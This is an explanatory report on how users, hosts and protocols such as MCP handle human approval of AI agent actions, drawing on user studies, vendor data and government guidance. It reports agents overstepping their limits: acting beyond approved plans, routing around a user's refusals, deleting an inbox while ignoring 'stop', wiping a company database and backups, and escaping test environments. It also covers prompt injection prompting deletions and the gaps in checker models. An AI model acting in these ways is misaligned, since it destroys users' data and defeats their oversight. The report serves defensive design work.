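Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people outside the software industry. Each of 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks that the study's script assigned to the agent, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

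| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Time spent, including setup | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| A model passes some actions and asks the user about the rest | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| The user sets "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 on average | 129 seconds | 40% |

People who saw every action therefore still let 40 per cent of the excess ones through. In one case, 12 of 34 people allowed the agent to permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had told it to touch. Participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they saw only 18 requests, in plain language, about matters they understood. They were also handling a stranger's inbox for a simulated day, which is quite different from handling their own for a working week.

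Yan expected standing rules to give people stronger control, but they gave weaker control. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide when those actions came up, and they then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The gap between standing rules and approval of every action was statistically reliable, but the gap between standing rules and the model's review was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much they had blocked.

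More effort does not reliably help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked agents' programming work by running tests and inspecting the output, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed flat even though their success varied from task to task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who read a detailed list of its steps missed small errors with large effects.

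Approval prompts sometimes lack the information a person needs to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble between agents and file systems, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in the script. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may be elsewhere in the task. It also cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs.

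### Thirty-three minutes a day

Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and the user spends ten seconds on each. That comes to 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Ten seconds is a fair guess for a quick look, since Yan's participants took about eight seconds per approval (142 ÷ 18). If only 5 per cent of the calls cannot be undone, and the host asks about those alone, the user gets ten questions:

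| What the host asks about | Prompts a day | At 10 seconds each | At 60 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 200 | 33 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Only the 5% that cannot be undone | 10 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Those, plus a fifth of the harmless calls because nobody labelled them | 48 | 8 minutes | 48 minutes |

A user who gets ten prompts a day can spend a full minute on each and open the file before she deletes it. She also stays well short of the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing. With 200 prompts a day, she passes that point a quarter of the way through the day.

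The 33-minute total doesn't reflect how disruptive it is to be interrupted 200 times while doing something else. A programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

The last row of the table depends on an invented figure, but it shows how much bad labels can reduce the saving. In that case, four fifths of the user's prompts would concern harmless calls, and she would have good reason to start skimming again.

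### Applications that never ask

Many MCP users do not face this problem, because their application never asks them to approve anything. In October 2025, however, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* found that four popular hosts, Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, asked users to confirm each call by default, though they could also run tools automatically. The hosts displayed calls in either an expanded view, which showed the tool's name, arguments and result, or a collapsed view, which hid them.

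Larger surveys were less encouraging. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, collected 1,723 applications from GitHub and used a language model to classify their code, checking samples by hand. They found these controls:

| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs of at least part of the MCP activity | 90.8% |
| A list or switch that sets in advance which servers or tools may run | 77.2% |
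| A step that holds a call until the user allows it | 37.2% |
| Neither of the last two | 20.0% |

The chat application NextChat, for example, passed the model's request straight to the tool and only logged it. Another, 5ire, had a dialog that let the user allow a tool always, once or never.

An approval step can exist in the code without users seeing it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits. Seven asked the user, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed. One decided from the tool's labels, one left the decision to a language model, and 32 had no approval step. Those 32 included all 16 development kits and 16 of the 25 finished applications, among them 5ire and Cline. Cline had asked by default in the 2025 comparison, so either it changed or the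 two teams read it differently.

The servers did not make up for this. From a sample of 1,000 servers in the official MCP registry, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own, with a margin of error from 82 to 95 per cent. Server and client developers each have a reasonable argument for expecting the other to ask. The developer of a server for mapping software had turned its confirmation off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", while the makers of development kits leave confirmation to whoever builds the application.

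Elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question through the host, was supposed to help here. The sample contained 168 tools that used it by default before a destructive action. If the host could not pass on the question, 38 refused to act and 30 went ahead. The other 100 fell back on a confirmation field that the model could fill in. When the researchers ran a test server with such a field on five hosts and kits, the model filled it in every time without asking anyone. They also found that hidden instructions could get several inexpensive models to delete things the user had not mentioned.

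Yao and colleagues then paired the destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7 per cent of the pairs, no step in the default setup required a person's approval. Adding seven commercial products, such as Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5 per cent, although the researchers had to rely on documentation for those. Every pair counts equally in these figures, however widely the application is used, so the share of real deletions that nobody approved could be quite different.

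### Asking only about risky calls

The most common answer to approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often, and only when it matters. Programmers already check some requests more carefully than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent said they take more care with requests to write, delete or raise privileges, and 98.1 per cent were more willing to grant read-only access.

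In MCP, a host would have to sort the calls by their annotations, the labels that a server's developer writes. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen in the 25 applications under different defaults:

| Default | Destructive calls with no approval | Destructive calls the server refuses | Prompts for tools that only look destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
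| Every host asks unless the label says the tool is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Full support for elicitation would barely change the first column, because so few servers use it. Changing the hosts' defaults would nearly close the gap, and MCP has had the labels needed for this since March 2025. But as the last column shows, most tools that only look destructive would also trigger a prompt, because their developers have not labelled them as safe.

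Better labels would help, but they would still describe a tool rather than a particular call to it. The delete_file tool has the same label whether the storage company keeps the file for thirty days or erases it at once. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be rolled back. A host could show that only if the server reported it for the particular file before the deletion, and no MCP label does so.

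Yao and colleagues propose a smaller addition, a capability that lets a host declare that it obtains human approval. Servers could then refuse calls only when nobody has asked the user. A host could declare this falsely, but under the last default in the table, servers would refuse even calls that a person had just approved in the host, because the servers cannot detect the approval.

### Approving the plan

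A user could instead approve a whole task once. The assistant would show her its plan: find the date of the budget meeting, list the drafts written before it, and delete those three files. She could spot a wrong date in the plan more easily than in a prompt that contains only a file path.

The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, although users may reject a plan because they prefer another method, not because they have noticed a danger. The timing of approval matters too. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when one early mistake can mean starting again.

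A plan protects the user only if the agent keeps to it. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and took a different route, and he could not tell whether that route respected his refusals. To hold an agent to a plan, a protocol would need to give the approved plan an identifier and a list of permitted actions, and require each call to refer to the plan so that the host or the server could refuse any action not on the list. AP2's open mandates do this for purchases, but MCP has nothing similar for files.

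The Agent Client Protocol lets a programmer reject an operation once or always, but Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to refuse a whole approach. A user could then forbid an agent from doing anything that needs their password, not just from reading their passwords file.

### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing the user's approval. In auto mode, a second model checks actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually tries another approach. The user finds out if the agent asks her, or if the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic made this mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same for most Claude applications. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable option,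 which Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes as handing final approval of boundary cases to a separate reviewer agent.

Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that 13.6 per cent of testers refused. In March, Anthropic reported that the mode's checker had missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary calls, or fewer than one in a day of 200 calls. Anthropic called the new mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

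The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not clearly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and might have used the two modes for different work.

In most of its misses in the March test, the checker identified the danger but treated something the user had said, such as "clean up the PR", as permission for more than she meant. Its design makes some of these mistakes hard to avoid. Anthropic gives the checker the user's messages and the agent's calls but not what the tools returned, to keep hostile text from influencing it. If the user asks her assistant to delete the drafts from before the meeting, the checker receives a call to delete budget-v1.docx, a name she never used, without the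 calendar entry or file list that led to it.

How the checker handles a suspicious action matters as much as whether it notices one. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. Anthropic's version blocks the action instead of asking the user, which avoids relying on a tired reader but also takes the decision away from the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

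MCP does not need to change for a host to work this way. But if each call had a field recording who or what approved it, the storage company could accept a model's approval when it can restore the file and require a person's approval for a permanent deletion.

### Interruption instead of prior consent

Users can also let the agent start, then stop it if it goes wrong. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2 per cent interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working. According to The Greek Courier, Anthropic's February study found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. The experienced users approved less in advance but were evidently still supervising.

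Interruption suits slow, reversible work, such as editing a program under version control, but does little to prevent a deletion that takes a fraction of a second. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox and ignore her when she told it to stop. Interruption also requires somebody to be watching, and two fifths of the programmers in Salerno's survey said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

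For interruption to work across companies, a protocol has to show the user each action as it happens, deliver her request to stop and let her reverse what the agent has already done. A2A's stream of updates partly meets the first requirement, but A2A does not guarantee that her request to stop will be delivered. Neither A2A nor MCP's labels show how long she can undo a deletion. A storage server could include that period in its confirmation, along with the call that restores the file. The user could then tell her assistant to delete all three drafts, look at the result after lunch and restore the one she still needed.

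## 2026: governments and formal standards bodies take part

The companies that write agent protocols have left human approval to application developers, and many applications never ask for it. A government could require it, much as California required websites to honor Global Privacy Control. In 2026 public bodies began to publish advice on agents, and older standards bodies worked on agents' permissions.

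Very little of this is binding yet. A protocol with no approval hook would break almost none of these rules, because they address the companies that build or use agents, and those companies can add an approval step outside the protocol.

### NIST starts with identity

In the United States, most of this work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical guidance but does not regulate private companies. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists the initiative's aims as agents that work securely for their users and work with each other, and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". NIST planned to help industry develop standards, support open-source protocols and fund research on agent security and identity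 (American National Standards Institute, 2026), but companies would still write the protocols.

The more detailed work came from another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. It published a concept paper on 5 February and took comments until 2 April (NIST, 2026). That gave people eight weeks to respond, compared with the five days that MCP's maintainers allow for changes to their governance rules.

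Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put dozens of questions to the public in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Several directly concern human approval. They asked how to "bind agent identity with human identity" so that a person can authorise an agent's action, how to trace the action back to that authorisation afterwards, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter without detection.

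People commonly undermine these aims by sharing their own passwords with agents. If the user gives her assistant her password for the storage company instead of a token of its own, and budget-v1.docx disappears, the company's log will show that she deleted it, even if the assistant did. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains sign-in standards, wrote in response to a related NIST inquiry that investigators in such cases cannot determine whether the person or the agent acted. Its members had seen private equity firms give AI assistants access to email and document systems this way.

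Agents that borrow their users' passwords can also defeat MCP's best approval mechanism, in which a server sends the user to its own web page to confirm an action such as a deletion. The sign-in is the evidence that the user was there, but an agent with her password can sign in and confirm its own request. Reliable approval therefore requires agents to have separate identities.

Booth and colleagues first limited the project to agents inside an organisation and set aside outside agents from untrusted sources. That excluded the storage company's hardest case, a request from an assistant that another company runs. They listed MCP among the standards to consider, but not A2A. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said at an industry conference that the NCCoE had later widened the project to include consumers' agents. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports his count of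 about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. Galluzzo also said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" before NIST begins this kind of work.

### A warning about asking too often

On 27 August, NIST published some of what it had learned. *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Galluzzo, lists "overusing Human-in-the-Loop approvals" among the poor practices that organisations should avoid, along with shared passwords and overly broad access.

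Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to an attack on sign-in systems. Many companies send a request to an employee's phone whenever somebody enters her password. A thief who has the password can trigger request after request until she taps "approve" to make them stop. Fisher and Galluzzo expect an agent that asks for approval too often to produce the same reflex, even without an attacker, and a reflexive approval is no evidence that she accepted responsibility for the action. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which supports this prediction.

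Their second complaint is that an agent could use elicitation, the MCP feature that lets a server ask the user a question, to ask for the user's password and then impersonate the user. They mention MCP's own warning against this, but not the link mode that the maintainers added in November 2025 to keep passwords out of the conversation.

Fisher and Galluzzo concede that "standards may not exist to govern this challenge" of deciding how often to ask for approval, and for which actions. They point to practices that companies are trying, such as letting a user approve a "flight plan" for a whole task. NIST's position therefore gives no official backing to a protocol designer who wants a rule that a person must approve every tool call.

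### The ten tenets

On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE, published ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, and the summary's main points can be set against the drafts example and against what the two protocols supply:

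| What NIST wants | For the drafts | What MCP and A2A supply |
|---|---|---|
| An identity for the agent, distinct from the user's and traceable to whoever launched it | The log names both the assistant and the user | MCP clients report their own names; A2A cards can carry optional signatures |
| Minimal, temporary and revocable access | A token for three files that expires within the hour | Optional authorization in MCP; A2A leaves the length and scope open |
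| A person brought in when the stakes rise | She confirms a permanent deletion but not a calendar lookup | Ways to ask, but no list of actions that require it |
| Permission kept separate from what the agent decides to try | The server refuses a fourth file, whatever the model chooses | Possible if the server checks tokens |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter | Somebody other than the assistant's maker can check the log | Nothing that either protocol requires |

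The third row is the closest NIST has come to asking for human approval. The principle ties approval to risk, which fits the August warning and the evidence on how people respond to prompts. But it applies to an organisation's identity system, not to the protocol, so an employer could satisfy it with a confirmation on its own sign-in page while using a protocol that has no approval message. An employer that never involved a person would fall short of the principle, and a protocol with no way to pause and ask would make it harder to meet.

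Biometric Update reports that NIST admits existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. According to the August post, credentials that tie an agent to a particular consumer were still at an early stage, and specifications for passing limited authority down a chain of agents were still emerging. NIST plans to demonstrate the principles in its laboratories. It plans to start with agents that help develop and run software, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. The end product will be a practice guide with example designs. The guide will show companies how to follow good practice, but it will not give anyone grounds to penalise a company that ignores it.

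A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, defines SI agents in nearly the same words the February paper used for AI agents. In these texts, "SI agent" therefore means an ordinary assistant like the one deleting drafts, and the term doesn't indicate how capable it is.

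### Advice on dangerous actions

Security agencies have been more willing than NIST to recommend human approval. On 1 May, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. They recommended human approval for high-risk actions, along with continuous monitoring and thorough logs, according to Enterprise Security Tech. They also advised companies to give agents low-risk tasks first.

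Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* describes one of the agencies' scenarios, in which an attacker tricks a component into misusing an agent with too many permissions. Because the agent acts under a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and the company takes longer to notice. Zuplo, which sells software for controlling agent traffic, acknowledges that neither this guidance nor NIST's project binds most teams, but expects both to matter through the security reviews that large customers carry out before buying. That is plausible, because voluntary guidance often takes effect this way and a supplier that cannot explain who approved a deletion may lose the contract.

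Singapore has taken a similar approach. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI, which advises organisations to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, including irreversible ones, and to check that approvers are still reviewing them properly. This framework is voluntary too, and it addresses organisations that deploy agents, not the developers of MCP or A2A.

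PocketOS, a company that makes software for car businesses, had already suffered the kind of failure the advice is meant to prevent. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* (December 2026) recounts how an agent doing a routine task in May encountered mismatched credentials and deleted the company's main database and its backups. The chief executive claimed that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without anyone's confirmation. If so, following the six agencies' advice would probably have saved the data, but no public body could have required PocketOS to follow it. David Soto, head of security at the security company Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting" and that officials should amend existing rules to spell out how they apply to agents.

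After several incidents in which AI companies' agents broke out of their test environments, NIST, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices on 16 October to help the companies that train agents handle such incidents. The practices include sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway and being able to stop the agent quickly. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government effort to advise on the risks of agents, but the guidance of 1 May came earlier.

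The agencies also defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody, including an attacker, instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. If the user's assistant deleted her whole photograph collection on its own initiative, the event could qualify, but it would not if a hidden message in a calendar invitation caused the deletion. An investigator would have to find out what the user had asked for and what the agent had read. A record of what she had approved would show much of what she had asked for, but MCP's tool calls contain no such record.

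### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has the only binding rule on human oversight in this group. Article 14 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, covers high-risk AI systems. These include systems that employers use to select job applicants, but not an assistant that tidies somebody's files. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must build oversight into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the customer to carry out. Article 26 then requires the customer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

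Take an agent that reads job applications through one MCP server and rejects candidates through another. The person overseeing it has to be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Under Article 14 the person can | For the hiring agent | What a protocol contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong | Know that it misreads foreign qualifications | Tool descriptions, which the server's developer writes |
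| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Read the hundredth rejection as carefully as the first | Nothing |
| Interpret its output correctly | See why it rejected somebody | At most some free text |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Put a candidate back on the list | A prompt before the rejection, if the host shows one |
| Intervene in its operation or stop it | Halt the run | In A2A, a request to cancel that may come too late |

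Nothing in the table amounts to approval in advance. An employer could let the agent reject candidates all day and have a recruiter review the decisions in the evening and reverse them where necessary. Depending on the risk, this might well satisfy Article 14. A provider can build the recruiter's review screen without support from MCP, so the lack of an approval hook in the protocol would not prevent compliance.

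One paragraph of the article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The customer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although laws on policing and border control can make exceptions. An agent that acted on such matches would need two human approvals before each action. The Act does not specify how software should record these approvals, so a police force and its supplier could agree on any format.

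The Act has few provisions on component suppliers. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of tools or components to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the provider needs. Suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. MCP's development kits are open source, so this rule places no duty on their maintainers to help the hiring agent's provider. A company that sold access to a hosted MCP server for recruitment could have to give that provider substantial information and technical help.

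An amendment to the Act, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. After those dates, a provider that ignores Article 14 risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is more.

Harmonised standards could still affect agent protocols. The Commission requests these European standards and then cites them in the EU's official journal, and a system that follows one is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. The Commission's request covers human oversight and record-keeping, but not agent protocols. If an oversight standard required each consequential tool call to carry a record of who approved it, providers would have a strong commercial reason to demand that the protocols they use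 include that field.

California's experience suggests why it helps to have a technical signal before a law requires it. Global Privacy Control already existed as a single line in a browser's request when the state began to enforce it, so the law could refer to something specific. A legislator who wanted to require evidence of approval from agents in 2026 would have had no equivalent in MCP to refer to. Protocol designers can therefore make a later law easier to write by adding a field for approval, even if nobody has to use it at first. I think this is the better argument for early work on approval, because it does not depend on the market adopting the field unprompted.

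### Narrower permissions at the IETF, drafts at the W3C

The IETF maintains OAuth, on which MCP's authorization framework rests. Much of its work that bears on agents concerns what a token permits, and NIST's August post cites several of these specifications. One of them, Rich Authorization Requests, became a published standard in 2023, before MCP existed. Ordinary OAuth permissions are broad labels such as "manage files". With this extension, the assistant could ask the storage company for a precise permission instead:

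```json
{"authorization_details": [
  {"type": "file_deletion",
   "locations": ["https://storage.example/files"],
   "actions": ["delete"],
   "files": ["drafts/budget-v1.docx",
             "drafts/budget-v2.docx",
             "drafts/budget-final-old.docx"]}]}
```

The storage company shows the user this list on its own page after she signs in. If she agrees, it issues a token that covers those deletions and expires at a set time, and the file server refuses anything else. This comes close to the approval object that AGNTCY found missing from A2A, because it ties a person's decision to an action, particular files and a time limit.

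The extension has two weaknesses for this purpose. Each company defines its own permission types, so an assistant that supports "file_deletion" at one storage company would have to support another format at the next. The extension is also optional, so an assistant can keep requesting "manage files", and an MCP server can accept the broad token without breaking any rule.

Other IETF drafts deal with agents that act through several programs. Transaction Tokens carry the user's identity and the limits of a request from one program to the next, so a payments service could check that an engineer's request covered only one restart. The draft is designed for programs within one trusted domain, typically a single organisation, so it would not carry the user's approval from her assistant's maker to the storage company. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) covers how a program proves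 its identity to the programs it calls.

Another draft, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, reduces how often people are asked for approval. An employer's sign-in service confirms an employee's identity to another application, and the employer's administrator, rather than the employee, decides which applications may connect. This helps companies control which services staff link to agents, and it removes a prompt that many people would have clicked through. It also means that the person whose account the agent uses may never have agreed to the connection. According to Biometric Update's report of Galluzzo's talk, commenters on the NCCoE's paper mostly favoured adapting standards like these over inventing new ones, so agent permissions are likely to develop in this direction.

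The W3C is at an earlier stage. Community groups are still working on WebMCP and on separate protocols between agents, and W3C members have not voted on the drafts. The WebMCP draft does not require a website to ask users before deleting their files. If the draft moves to a formal working group, the group's members could add that requirement before browsers outside the Chrome trial depend on it.

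## July to December 2026: the stateless revision and what can still change

On 28 July 2026 MCP's maintainers revised the protocol, although it was by then so widely installed that it should have been hard to change. The new revision, the fifth according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), removed the handshake that opened every connection and the sessions that many servers kept afterwards. It also redesigned how servers ask users questions, but left the clause on human approval unchanged.

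### One request before and after

Suppose the assistant wants to delete the budget drafts with a single call to delete_files. Under the November 2025 revision, the client first had to introduce itself (these examples leave out the routine HTTP lines):

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "initialize",
 "params": {"clientInfo": {"name": "assistant", "version": "1.0"},
            "capabilities": {"elicitation": {}},
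            "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25"}}
```

A server that kept sessions replied with an identifier, and the client attached it to everything it sent afterwards:

```http
Mcp-Session-Id: 5d2e-77ab

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_files",
            "arguments": {"pattern": "drafts/budget-*.docx"}}}
```

Since July, one message does both jobs:

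```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: delete_files
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 9, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_files",
            "arguments": {"pattern": "drafts/budget-*.docx"},
            "_meta": {
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
                {"name": "assistant", "version": "1.0"},
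              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":
                {"elicitation": {}}}}}
```

A client uses the "elicitation" entry to inform the server that the client can put a question to the user. Clients used to declare this once per connection and now do so with every call, so a host could include the entry while somebody is at the keyboard and leave it out overnight. The entry describes what the software supports, not whether anyone is there. But if a storage company refused permanent deletions without the entry, it would then refuse them at night.

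### Why operators wanted the change

A busy storage company runs several identical copies of its server behind a load balancer that spreads requests among them. If one copy kept a session in its own memory, the others could not access it, so the company had to tie each client to one copy or make all the copies share a store of sessions. @IT describes this as the obstacle to running MCP on many machines. With self-contained requests, any copy can handle any call.

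Sessions had also made it harder for a server to ask the user a question. A server that asked one in the middle of a call had to keep the connection open until the answer arrived, and the copy that asked had to keep running. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase said in the Model Context Protocol release announcement that the company had planned for a while to support elicitation but could not do it easily because its server ran without sessions. The monitoring company Honeycomb, where agents now make nearly a fifth of the interactive queries each month, expected the release to let it use elicitation at scale.

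The maintainers picked these statements for an announcement, so they are not a representative sample. They may still explain part of the low use of elicitation that Yao and colleagues found. MCP had offered a way to ask users questions such as "Delete 3 files?" for thirteen months, but some operators could not use it without rebuilding their systems. The operators' wish for simpler servers happened to favor the same change as users' interest in being asked.

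The new design can also leave users less informed about what they are approving. A server that has to remember something between calls now gives the model a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. A search tool might return "sel_72" to stand for the three drafts, and the deletion call would contain only that. Model Context Protocol presents handles as an improvement because the model can see them and combine them across tools. But a user who is shown "delete sel_72" learns less than one who is shown a path. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) also warns that a handle without limits or an expiry date becomes a token with unlimited power.

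### "Delete 3 files?" in two calls

The new way of asking is called Multi Round-Trip Requests. The server no longer contacts the client in the middle of a call. It ends the call early, with a reply that contains the question:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 9,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "input_required",
   "inputRequests": {
     "confirm": {
       "method": "elicitation/create",
       "params": {
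         "message": "Delete 3 files?",
         "mode": "form",
         "requestedSchema": {
           "required": ["confirmed"],
           "properties": {"confirmed": {"type": "boolean"}},
           "type": "object"}}}},
   "requestState": "v1.Zk9xQ2..."}}
```

The host shows the question to the user. When she has answered, the client makes the whole call again, with a new identifier, the answer, and the "requestState" string exactly as it came (the metadata is left out here):

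```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 10, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "delete_files",
   "arguments": {"pattern": "drafts/budget-*.docx"},
   "inputResponses": {
     "confirm": {"action": "accept",
                 "content": {"confirmed": true}}},
   "requestState": "v1.Zk9xQ2..."}}
```

Any copy of the server can handle this second call, delete the files and reply with the result type "complete". It needs no stored record of the first call, because the server put the information needed into requestState and the client sent it back. The client must not read or change that string.

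Servers may now ask questions only while they are handling a request. The format enforces this rule because a server can send a question only as the reply to a call. Every prompt therefore results from a call that the user or her agent started, though she may not have wanted that call. If a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation made the model request the deletion, the prompt would still trace back to the model.

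The change takes real work for programmers. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) recommends restructuring the server's code, because a function that used to pause at the question now ends there and starts from the top on the second call. If the server asks about deleting three files that match drafts/budget-*.docx, then looks up the pattern again after the user agrees, it will also delete a fourth draft she saved in the meantime. The list she approved therefore has to go into requestState.

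The question can still be poor. The maintainers' example, "Delete 3 files?", gives the number of files but not their names. The specification also lets a server repeat the question on each new attempt until it has what it needs. Körbächer recommends that servers stop after a sensible number of rounds, but the protocol sets no limit, so a badly written server could wear a user down.

### What the answer proves

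The second call does not prove that a person answered. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* has the client gather the information "from the user or other sources". This wording is reasonable because the same mechanism also serves requests that need no person, such as one for a list of folders. But the reply to a confirmation has the same form whether or not a person gave it. The official Ruby software development kit, described in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, handles the exchange automatically once a developer has registered a function to answer questions. That function can open a window on the user's screen or return "accept" without asking the user.

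Under the specification's security rules, servers MUST treat the requestState string as if an attacker controlled it. If the string affects what a caller may do, they MUST protect it so that they can detect any change, for example with a code computed from its contents and a secret key. In Körbächer's example, the string records step 1 and three files to delete. A malicious client changes it to step 2 and a file it chooses, and an unprotected server resumes there as if it already had consent.

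The code proves only that the server wrote the string. The client writes the answer next to it and can set that answer to "true" whatever the user said, so a dishonest client gains little by forging the state.

Servers SHOULD also tie the string to the account that made the call, to the original request and to a short expiry time. These measures stop one customer from reusing another's confirmation, or from using a confirmation given for her drafts to delete her photographs, but they do not limit a confirmation to a single use. Suppose the user creates a new budget-v1.docx a few minutes after confirming the deletion of the old one. If the client, or someone who had copied the message, then sent the confirmed call again, the server could delete the new file under the old consent. To prevent this, the server has to keep its own record of used confirmations.

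A server can at least catch some false answers by putting the time of the question into the protected string and checking how long the answer took. A "yes" after fifty milliseconds did not come from anyone who read the question, but a slower one could still come from a program that waited.

The link to the server's own web page, which MCP added in November 2025, remains the better evidence of the user's approval, and the July revision simplified it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the maintainers removed the message that told the client when the user had finished on the page. The client now repeats the call, and the storage company checks its own records to see whether she signed in and agreed, so it does not need to rely on what the client reports about her decision.

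Some clients cannot ask the user questions. When a destructive tool requires confirmation, Körbächer wants these clients to get a clean refusal. Most of the tools that Yao and colleagues studied did not give one. The July text forbids servers to send a question to a client that has not declared support for it, but each server's developer still decides whether a tool can go ahead without an answer.

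### Three features on the way out

The July revision deprecated sampling, roots and logging. They still work and stay in every version the maintainers publish within a year, but new programs should not use them.

| Feature | What it did | Suggested replacement | What changes for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A server asked the host's model for text | The server calls an AI company's service itself | She can no longer review the request or the answer |
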